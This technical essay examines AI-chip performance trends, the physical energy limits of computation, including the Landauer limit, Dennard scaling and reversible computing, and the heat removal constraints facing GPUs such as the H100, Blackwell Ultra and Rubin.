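The best FP32 speed since the forecast is 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, from AMD's MI300X. That is above the bottom of the predicted range and well below the top. It also came early. AMD's MI250X reached 4.8 × 10^13 in November 2021, and at one doubling every 2.69 years the best chip of December 2023 would have reached about 8 × 10^13, half of what the MI300X did. AMD's next chip was no faster in FP32, but even in August 2025 the trend line had climbed only to about 1.3 × 10^14. (One older chip has a higher figure on paper. The Chinese company Biren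 gave 2.6 × 10^14 for its BR100 of August 2022.)

Among NVIDIA's chips alone, the speed of ordinary cores has not risen since 2022, when the L40 reached 9.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. None of the company's later chips in Epoch AI's data has beaten that. This looks like the predicted plateau arriving years early, but NVIDIA used its additional transistors elsewhere, and FP16 speed on tensor cores rose by a factor of 2.5 from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra has two large dies where the H100 has one, yet its ordinary cores are together only 1.2 times as fast. If clock rate and density stayed about the same, the number of transistors per ordinary core rose by about two thirds, whereas the forecast was that designers would eventually use fewer per core.

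Blackwell Ultra reaches 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in TF32, which is above the forecast's ceiling. This doesn't refute the forecast, because TF32 runs on tensor cores, which the forecast excludes. Some comparisons list TF32 speed as FP32, which can make the chip appear to exceed the ceiling.

So far, chips have ruled out only the lowest part of the predicted range. If speeds grew at the forecast rate from the MI300X onwards, they would reach 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2031, within the predicted window for the end of progress. Epoch AI's FP32 entries stop at August 2025, so they leave out the GPUs of 2026.

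Even at the predicted date, chip data won't be a clean test of the forecast's first kink, because the forecast uses node names as its measure of transistor size. The size implied by the name of TSMC's A14 node is just below the forecast's median limit, but manufacturers plan to keep increasing transistor density long after A14.

The larger problem is that the forecast is for a kind of speed that AI developers have mostly stopped using. They train on tensor cores, using numbers with fewer bits. Tensor-core speed has risen much faster, and anyone estimating the speed of future AI chips needs to explain why.

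### Why published growth rates disagree

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 102 NVIDIA GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years. Epoch AI's figure for both was 2.3 years.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two groups handled tensor cores. Epoch AI kept tensor and ordinary cores in separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them, reasoning that the two compete for space on the same chip, and counted whichever was faster. They also counted TF32 as 32-bit speed. Their series therefore jump when tensor cores arrive, in 2017 for 16-bit numbers and in 2020 for TF32, and a trend line fitted through these jumps makes them look like years of steady growth.

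NVIDIA's Tesla C870 of 2007, the first chip in the record, did 0.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP32. The ordinary cores of Blackwell Ultra, the last chip, do 80 × 10^12. That is about 230 times as fast, or one doubling every 2.3 years, the same as Epoch AI's rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Blackwell Ultra's tensor cores do 2,250 × 10^12 on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI gives 2,500 × 10^12. The lower figure is 6,400 times the C870's speed, or one doubling every 1.4 years. The extra factor of 28 came from moving to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores.

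Both rates are accurate for the past, but the slower one is a better guide to the future because a manufacturer can switch from ordinary cores to tensor cores only once.

### Huang's law

A still faster rate is called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes an early version from the Wall Street Journal's Christopher Mims, who wrote in 2020 that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. By 2024, NVIDIA was presenting a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

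That thousandfold gain compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 × 10^12 operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 × 10^12. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers and includes a doubling from skipping zeros. For 16-bit numbers without skipping, the B200 does 2,250 × 10^12, about 120 times as many as the P100, which is still a doubling every 1.2 years. The remaining factor of 9 came from changing the task by using shorter numbers and skipping zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that projections should exclude this factor because the number of bits can't keep falling.

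### NVIDIA's own breakdown

The company has published its own explanation of an earlier thousandfold gain. The slides for NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by its chief scientist, Bill Dally, compare the K20X of 2012 with the H100 on inference (running a trained model). Speed rose from about 4 × 10^12 to 4,000 × 10^12 operations per second, and the slides list these sources:

- shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 8, for a factor of about 16
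- more complex instructions, for about 12.5
- smaller transistors, from 28 nm to 5 nm by node name, for about 2.5

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* adds the last of the four factors, a factor of 2 from skipping zeros, which brings their product to exactly 1,000.

The factor of 16 matches a rule of thumb that a multiplier's size grows with roughly the square of the number of bits it handles. Going from 32 bits to 8 divides the number of bits by 4 and the size of the circuit by 16. In finished chips, the benefit of each reduction is often smaller, because memory and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles a tensor core's speed.

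The factor of 12.5 comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. The chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, whether the instruction performs one multiplication or hundreds. According to NVIDIA slides from the 2021 MLSys conference, this overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic itself for a single 16-bit multiply-add, and 5 times for an instruction that multiplied and summed four pairs of numbers. For the instructions that tensor cores execute, which multiply whole blocks of matrices, the overhead was only 22% of the arithmetic's energy with 16-bit numbers and 16% with 8-bit integers. NVIDIA introduced these instructions over several generations of chips, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to credit the whole factor of 12.5 to the H100's generation.

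The factor of 2.5 for smaller transistors looks too low. The H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X in plain FP32 on ordinary cores, without any help from shorter numbers, matrix instructions or skipped zeros. Some of that speedup may come from larger dies and higher power, neither of which is on NVIDIA's list, but much of it must come from fitting in more cores. Since the listed factors already multiply to 1,000, the other factors must include the benefit of having more transistors. For example, the gain from tensor cores depends partly on transistor size, because a 28 nm die could not have held nearly as many of them.

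As with the regression, the causes are hard to separate, because smaller transistors make other improvements possible and an analyst can credit the result to either shrinking or design. NVIDIA, which designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, credits most of it to design. It would also be wrong to credit shrinking with nearly everything, because between the K20X and the H100, the best inference speed rose about 60 times more than FP32 speed did, and that extra gain needed new circuits and new number formats.

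### Larger chips and more power since 2022

Comparing NVIDIA's H100 with its Blackwell Ultra, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list as the B300, helps separate the sources of recent gains because transistor size hardly changed between them. Both chips use variants of the same TSMC process.

If each chip uses its shortest number format, speed rose from about 2,000 × 10^12 to 14,000 × 10^12 operations per second, a factor of 7. That breaks down as follows:

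7.1 ≈ 2 (a second die) × 1.14 (more speed per die) × 3.1 (4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit)

In three years, NVIDIA's engineers increased the speed of a single die by about 14%, excluding the gain from the new format, or by about 26% using Epoch AI's higher figure for Blackwell Ultra. Adding a second die was the obvious next step because the H100's die was already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

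The gain from 4-bit numbers is larger than the usual doubling, and NVIDIA got some of it by giving up speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need. NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100, at 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and then fell so far that AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that NVIDIA reassigned the transistors to shorter formats. It can't do this again on the same scale, because little 64-bit hardware is left to remove.

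Power rose too, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,100 for the B300. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast on 16-bit numbers but uses 1.6 times the power, so it does only about 1.45 times as many operations per joule as the H100 did three years earlier. Between 2007 and 2025, the power of each year's fastest NVIDIA chip grew 6.4 times, from 171 to 1,100 watts. Since 16-bit speed rose 6,400 times, higher power accounts for a factor of about 6 and better efficiency for a factor of about 1,000. The earliest chips had no 16-bit hardware, so that efficiency gain includes the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

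The power figures are approximate because Del Sozzo and colleagues use the manufacturer's thermal rating, which they say is often about two thirds of a chip's maximum power draw. NVIDIA's peak speeds are based on a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly.

### Which gains can be repeated

| Source of speed | Past gain | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times by NVIDIA's count, probably more | About 3.2 times the logic density by 2038, on imec's roadmap |
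| Shorter numbers | 16 times, from 32 bits to 8 | 2 to 3 times from 8 bits to 4, then very little |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 times | At most 1.16 times from removing overhead |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | Uncertain, and useful only for some models |
| More dies per chip | 2 times since 2022 | Repeatable, at a similar increase in cost and power |
| More power | 6.4 times since 2007 | Repeatable as far as cooling allows |

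Matrix instructions are the clearest case of a gain that is nearly used up. Their overhead is 16%, so a design that spent no energy on handling instructions would save only 0.16 of every 1.16 joules. Larger blocks can still help in other ways, such as by reusing data and reducing demand on memory, but another 12.5-fold gain isn't available.

Shorter numbers can still make training a little faster. Blackwell Ultra already has circuits for 4-bit numbers, so any further gain depends mostly on whether developers can train good models with them. Halving the length again is unlikely to help ordinary training, because even a 4-bit number can take at most sixteen values.

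These figures allow a rough estimate for a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers today. The estimate assumes that logic density rises 3.2 times by 2038, that designers convert all of the increase into speed, that 4-bit training works and gives a further factor of 3.1, and that instruction overhead disappears. A single die would then be about 11 times as fast, doubling in speed every three and a half years. By comparison, NVIDIA's inference speed rose a thousandfold in about a decade. The estimate is generous in that it ignores memory and assumes that energy per operation falls fast enough for the chip to use all those transistors at once, but it also leaves out future inventions.

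People in the industry would object to that last omission. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on NVIDIA's blog, reports Dally's view that each new processor now takes effort and ingenuity to invent and test "fresh ingredients", while an earlier generation of engineers could rely on the physics of smaller transistors. The record partly supports him, since few people in 2012 would have predicted a factor of 200 from number formats and instructions. But inventions of that size don't come at regular intervals, which is a reason for caution. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because so much of the recent gain came from short-term measures such as lower precision and multiple dies.

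Improvement in AI chips shows no sign of stopping yet. In figures updated in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Adding dies does little to raise performance per dollar, because a chip with twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make. Some of the growth must therefore have come from better designs, number formats that use fewer bits, or lower prices.

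Adding dies and adding power are the only entries in the table that manufacturers can repeat without a new idea, but neither reduces the energy each operation uses. Four dies like those in the B300, run at the same speed, would draw about 2,200 watts in one package, and eight would draw about 4,400.

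## How much energy each operation must cost

A chip spends most of its energy charging and discharging tiny capacitors. Each transistor's gate forms one with its channel, and each wire forms one with the wires around it. To turn a 0 into a 1, the chip fills the capacitor with charge from the power supply, and to turn the 1 back into a 0, it drains the charge to ground. With capacitance *C* and supply voltage *V*, one such cycle costs

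energy per cycle = *C* × *V*²

Half of the energy drawn from the supply to charge a capacitor becomes heat in the circuit's resistance as the capacitor charges, and the other half becomes heat as it discharges. Halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy, so for decades lowering the voltage was one of the industry's best ways to save power.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so each cycle uses about a third as much energy. The smaller transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so it uses about half the power. Since twice as many fit on the same area, the power per square millimetre stays the same. Under Dennard scaling, each new generation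 of chips could have twice the transistors and a faster clock without producing more heat.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a transistor that is off holds them back with an energy barrier. The share of electrons with enough energy to cross a barrier of height *E* is about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lowering the gate voltage by one volt raises the barrier by at most one electronvolt. To cut the current tenfold, the gate voltage therefore has to drop by at least

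(*kT* / *q*) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at 300 K

where *q* is the charge of an electron. Engineers call this the limit of 60 millivolts per decade. No length appears in the formula, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help, and heat makes matters worse. At 85 °C the figure is 71 millivolts.

A transistor that turns on at 0.3 volts has room for five of these tenfold cuts, so at zero volts it passes at most a hundred-thousandth of its turn-on current. If designers halve the turn-on voltage to save energy, leakage rises about 300-fold. If they lower only the supply voltage, less voltage is left to drive current and the circuit slows down. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current. (CMOS is the standard technology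 that pairs n-type with p-type transistors.) Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% cuts its energy per cycle by only 30%. Twice as many transistors running at 1.4 times the clock rate would then double the power per square millimetre with every generation. Designers responded by holding the clock rate down. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and even the fastest desktop processors still run at less than twice that rate. The H100, which has far more transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

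Even at a constant clock speed, power per square millimetre rises 1.4 times per generation. If cooling allowed no increase, only about 17% of a chip's transistors could work at full rate after five generations. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Real chips have done better, partly because cooling improved and voltages still fell slightly, but the power limit has shaped their design. Much of a modern chip is memory, in which few cells switch at any moment, or specialised circuits that sit idle until a program uses them.

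Leakage has wasted less power than engineers had feared. It grew from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10% at 100 nm, and industry projections from the early 2000s had it overtaking switching power within the decade. Manufacturers then reduced it by changing the transistor's shape. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors leaking 10 nanoamperes each, a figure for older designs, would waste 520 watts, while the same number of low-leakage fin transistors would waste about 0.01 watts. The second figure is probably too low for a chip built for speed, since designers use leakier transistors where they need fast switching. Even so, leakage now increases energy use mainly indirectly, because keeping it small requires a higher voltage, which raises the energy of every switching operation on the chip.

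### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. A box containing a single gas molecule shows where it comes from. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule's side stands for the bit, with left meaning 0 and right meaning 1. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on. To do that, one removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. A single molecule in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*v*, so halving the volume takes

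work = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln 2

At constant temperature the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K it comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (The paper by Ho and colleagues gives 4 × 10^-21, which is *kT* without the factor of ln 2, but their results don't depend on it.)

The limit falls with temperature, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269 °C using an estimated five times the limit at that temperature. The limit there is about 1/70 of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator uses about 70 joules to pump out each joule of heat, which brings the total back to about five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators use several times more.

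A working transistor needs much more than the Landauer limit of *kT* ln 2, because the same thermal motion that causes leakage can flip a bit. If a barrier of height *E* separates 0 from 1, the chance of an accidental flip per attempt is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). At the Landauer limit that chance is one half, so the bit stores nothing. At ten times the limit it is about one in a thousand, which is useless without heavy error correction. The H100's 80 billion transistors go through about 2 × 10^28 transistor-cycles in five years. Keeping the expected number of accidental flips to one over that time requires a barrier of about 65 *kT*, or 94 times the Landauer limit. Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, used the same reasoning and put the practical minimum at about 100 *kT*, or 4 × 10^-19 joules.

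The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit. The need for reliability accounts for a factor of about 100. The rest comes from the many transistors used in each operation, the wires between them and a supply voltage far above the thermal minimum.

### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how far the energy per operation could fall if manufacturers optimised everything within the present technology. They considered 4-bit operations, the cheapest that AI developers use, and added up two terms:

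energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They gave each input a range and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges, with equal weight on each factor of ten.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | Size of a 4-bit multiplier, with little or much overhead |
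| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 F/m | 2 × 10^-10 F/m | Today's value at the high end |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | IRDS forecast at the high end |

The estimate of how many transistors switch per operation starts with a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders take 368 transistors, or perhaps 300 after optimisation. In practical devices about a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives the low estimate of 30 switches. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would take about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on 16-bit arithmetic, it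 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare multiplier.

The voltage range excludes the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts. At a tenfold change in current per 60 millivolts, a transistor with a 36-millivolt swing passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues judged that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. Other researchers have found that several real circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that voltage, the circuits run so slowly that the extra energy they leak during each operation exceeds the energy they save on switching.

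The simulation's central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, which has no 4-bit circuits, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so efficiency could improve about 200-fold under this estimate. In their summary, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

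### Why wires matter as much as transistors

With every input at its middle value, the transistors in this model use 52 attojoules (10^-18 joules) per operation and the wires use 55. The wires' share has grown over time because a transistor's capacitance falls as it shrinks, while a wire's capacitance per metre hardly changes. Wire capacitance per metre depends mostly on the ratio between the wire's size and its distance from its neighbours, which stays the same when both shrink together. This capacitance has been about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.1 picojoules. Ho and colleagues put a complete 16-bit operation at around 0.15 picojoules.

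Each way to lower the capacitance has a drawback. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Better insulators could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. The best of these materials also tend to be too brittle for chip production. Spacing the wires farther apart makes the circuit larger, so the wires have to be longer.

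The range for wire length looks optimistic. Its low end assumes a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, far below the 39 nm that imec projects for 2038. Even at a pitch of 30 nm, which SemiWiki considers possible, the wire length would be 150 nm, three times the model's middle value, and the ceiling would drop by about half. Stacking circuits in layers might shorten the wires without reducing the pitch.

The published range for the wires' efficiency, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, also contains an error. Those numbers follow from using the voltage instead of its square. The correct range is 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The central estimate is roughly what the squared formula should give, so the error probably didn't affect the simulation.

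A more important omission is the energy needed to fetch data from memory. The model covers only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits, while fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules by the paper's figures. At the ceiling, the energy for fetching one 4-bit number would be enough for over 90,000 operations. A chip could approach the ceiling only if it reused each value an enormous number of times before fetching another, or if fetching took far less energy.

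### How much room the newest chips have left

NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, does 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. (The company also lists 50 × 10^15, but that figure counts operations on zeros that the chip skips.) Its power is less certain. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one data sheet comparison, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a final rating of 2,300 watts. The table uses the higher figure.

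| Format | Ceiling (10^12 FLOP/J) | H100 (10^12 FLOP/J) | Room above H100 | Rubin (10^12 FLOP/J) | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 290 | 1.4 | 210 times | 1.7 | 170 times |
| FP8 | 1,200 | 2.8 | 420 times | 7.6 | 150 times |
| FP4 | 4,700 | none | – | 15 | 310 times |

If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, its energy efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic would have room to improve about 240-fold. NVIDIA also describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including everything else on the site, and leaves room for about a 340-fold improvement. AMD lists a slightly higher 4-bit speed for its MI455X, launched in July 2026, but no power figure. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts the power above 2 kilowatts, which would leave room for at least a 230-fold improvement.

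The 4-bit row is the most direct comparison, because the model was made for 4-bit operations and the other rows assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Rubin roughly follows that rule from 16 bits to 8, where its speed rises 4.4 times, but its speed only doubles from 8 bits to 4. If energy instead grew in direct proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times higher, and the H100's efficiency could rise about 830 times before reaching it. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin does only about 1.2 times as many operations per joule as the H100 did four years earlier, so most of the recent gain in efficiency came with the shorter formats.

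This room for improvement in efficiency matters for the largest training runs. A three-month run at Epoch AI's latency wall of 2 × 10^31 FLOP would draw about 1,800 gigawatts at the H100's 16-bit efficiency, even with full utilisation, and about 9 gigawatts at the efficiency ceiling.

### The industry's more pessimistic reading

Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, note that the semiconductor industry's public roadmaps project only about a twofold gain in the energy efficiency of logic gates over the next dozen years. They attribute this to the voltage that a reliable switch needs, which shrinking the transistor cannot reduce. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.6 volts saves only 27% of the energy, so the rest of the twofold gain has to come from lower capacitance.

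The twofold and 200-fold figures are compatible because the model estimates what physics would allow if engineers could lower the voltage to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts and cut capacitance by up to ten times, while the roadmaps describe what manufacturers expect to build. The model's high-end values for capacitance, wire length and voltage are close to the IRDS forecasts for 2037. With these values and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives a limit of 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, about 16 times Rubin's figure and a twentieth of the central estimate. Reaching even this limit would require designs with less overhead than today's.

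Past forecasts also give some reason for pessimism. In 2004, Frank expected transistors to reach the 100 *kT* reliability limit in 8 to 15 years if their switching energy kept falling. But 2023 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, where he later worked, show the energy of a logic signal levelling off near 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030, about 500 times that limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a logic signal drives several transistors and the wires between them, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

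Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a start-up that is developing an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the pessimistic reading. But the roadmaps he relies on come from the wider industry, and his interest has no bearing on whether the voltage argument is correct.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information. An AND gate erases some whenever it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that result. A reversible circuit keeps enough extra information to reconstruct its inputs, so the limit does not apply to its logic operations. Frank (2018) argued in *Back to the Future* that reversible computing is the only way for the efficiency of general digital computing to keep rising indefinitely.

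The practical savings come from recovering the charge. A conventional chip connects each capacitor abruptly to the full supply voltage, which wastes ½*CV*² in the circuit's resistance *R*. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time *t*, the current is only *CV*/*t*, and the loss becomes

loss per ramp = (*RC* / *t*) × *C* × *V*²

Raising the voltage gradually over 20 times *RC* wastes a tenth as much energy as connecting the supply abruptly. Lowering the voltage gradually then returns most of the stored energy to the supply, which has to be a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. It needs reversible logic because the chip can withdraw the charge smoothly only if it still has a record of which capacitors are charged.

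Slowing the ramps reduces the loss only up to a point, because transistors leak the whole time. The resistive loss is inversely proportional to *t*, while the leakage loss grows with *t*, so the total is lowest where the two are equal. Frank, posting as mikepfrank on a technology forum, put the greatest possible saving near the square root of the ratio between a transistor's on and off currents. A ratio of a million would allow about a thousandfold saving. Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. By Frank's rule, that would require a ratio of about 16 million, and it would also require a nearly lossless resonator.

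Engineers have so far demonstrated much less. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible test chips in the 1990s, and *Reversible and Adiabatic Computing* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2014) estimated from a design for an arithmetic unit that savings of 10 to 100 times were possible. In August 2025, Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which Frank describes in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* as the first to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself. Fudzilla's *Ice River chip promises to recycle energy instead of frying it away* (2025) quotes him as putting the saving at about 30%. That agrees with Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which reports savings by a factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The chip ran at 500 megahertz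 and used a 22 nm process, many generations behind the H100's. These are the company's own measurements, and a 30% saving on an adder is less than a conventional design would gain from a few years of progress.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) objects that reversible gates would not save the energy lost in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, which is 30 to 60% of the total in conventional chips. Even if the gates saved all the rest, efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3. A fully adiabatic chip would also ramp the voltage on its wires, which answers much of the objection but requires redesigning the entire chip.

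Reversible circuits are also larger and slower. They need additional transistors and wires to keep the extra information, and they often have to run a calculation backwards to clear intermediate results, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Each operation also takes longer, but Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so two slowed chips can do the work of one using half the power.

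Doubling the number of chips to halve their electricity use would lose an AI developer money today. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at 30,000 dollars and its electricity over five years at about 3,000, so the developer would spend 30,000 dollars on a second chip to save 1,500 on electricity. NVIDIA charges far more than the chip costs to make, and the trade would be less unfavorable if silicon were cheaper. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) suggests that reversible chips could become worthwhile as manufacturers stack circuits in layers and the cost per transistor falls. They would be most useful where a developer can afford more silicon but can't supply the power to run it or remove its heat.

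## How fast heat can be removed from a chip

Heat from a chip's transistors crosses several layers of material on its way to the air outside the building, and each layer needs a difference in temperature to push the heat through. Added together, these differences determine how much hotter the transistors get than the coolant:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees each watt of heat warms the chip. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* reports a 2021 measurement of 0.064 °C per watt for a large liquid-cooled package. At that resistance, a chip drawing 700 watts, like NVIDIA's H100, would run about 45 °C hotter than its surroundings.

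### From the transistors to the outside air

The die of an AI chip sits face down, so its heat leaves upwards through the silicon. The heat then crosses a thin layer of thermal interface material, a paste or soft metal that fills the tiny gaps between surfaces. It passes through a copper lid and a second layer of interface material into the cold plate, a metal block with water running through it. The water carries the heat to a heat exchanger, which passes it to the building's water loop. NVIDIA lists four main ways to move heat from that loop to the outdoors, including mechanical chillers, which work like refrigerators. Dry coolers, which blow outdoor air over the pipes, use less energy but can't cool the water below the outdoor temperature.

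The temperature rise across a flat layer is the heat flux times the layer's thickness, divided by its thermal conductivity. The table applies this formula to the H100, using typical thicknesses and textbook conductivities. The values for a real package can easily differ by a factor of two in any row.

| Part of the path | Assumption | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.78 mm thick | 4.5 °C |
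| Interface material | Two layers, each 0.05 mm thick | 11 °C |
| Copper lid | 3 mm thick | 6.5 °C |
| Cold plate to water | 0.1 °C per watt for each square centimetre | 8.6 °C |
| Warming of the water | 1 litre a minute | 10 °C |

The total is about 41 °C, and the interface material contributes the most. It conducts heat about 50 times worse than copper, so a layer 0.05 mm thick resists heat flow as much as 2.5 mm of copper. Pumping water faster reduces only the last two rows. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a TSMC test in which cold plates stopped cooling any better above 4 litres a minute because the interface material had become the bottleneck.

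### Why chips have a maximum temperature

In *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (1981), Tuckerman and Pease put the usual maximum chip temperature at 50 to 100 °C above room temperature. Circuits stop working properly well below silicon's melting point of over 1,400 °C.

Transistors leak more current when they are hot. One that turns on at 0.3 volts leaks about six times as much at 85 °C as at room temperature. The leakage produces more heat, which causes more leakage. Chips also age faster, because heat speeds up processes such as the drift of copper atoms along wires. With a typical activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 85 to 95 °C nearly doubles the rate of wear. Copper's resistance also rises by about 4% for every 10 °C, which delays signals and can make a circuit miss its clock pulse.

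These problems begin wherever the chip is hottest, so a GPU has to slow down when one spot overheats, even if the rest of the die is cool. Arithmetic units that are busy every cycle produce far more heat than the memory next to them. If a spot one millimetre wide gives off three times the H100's average heat flux, its centre will be only about 6 °C hotter than the silicon around it, because much of the extra heat spreads sideways. A wider spot with the same heat flux would be hotter.

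Thinner silicon also makes a chip hotter, because there is less material to spread the heat. TSMC's A16 and A12 nodes will need thinner silicon because they deliver power from the back of the chip. imec (2025) estimated from simulations that this change could make chips about 14 °C hotter. That is nearly a quarter of the allowable rise if a chip can run at most 60 °C above its coolant.

### The heat flux of current accelerators

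The H100 gives off 700 watts from a die of 814 square millimetres, an average heat flux of 86 watts per square centimetre. That is about ten times the heat flux of an electric cooker's hotplate.

HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Rubin as two dies of around 800 square millimetres each. The table assumes the same area for Blackwell Ultra, which also has two large dies.

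| Chip | Power (W) | Die area (cm²) | Average heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 8.1 | 86 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,100 | about 16 | 69 |
| Rubin, earlier rating | 1,800 | about 16 | 113 |
| Rubin, reported final rating | 2,300 | about 16 | 144 |

These figures slightly overstate the heat flux from the dies, since the power ratings include the memory stacks beside them. Blackwell Ultra has a lower heat flux than the H100 because it spreads its power over twice the silicon. Rubin also has twice the silicon, but it has 336 billion transistors, about 2.1 times as many per square centimetre as the H100, and its heat flux is 1.7 times as high. Power per transistor fell by only about a fifth, so most of the increase in density became an increase in heat flux.

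### Air cooling

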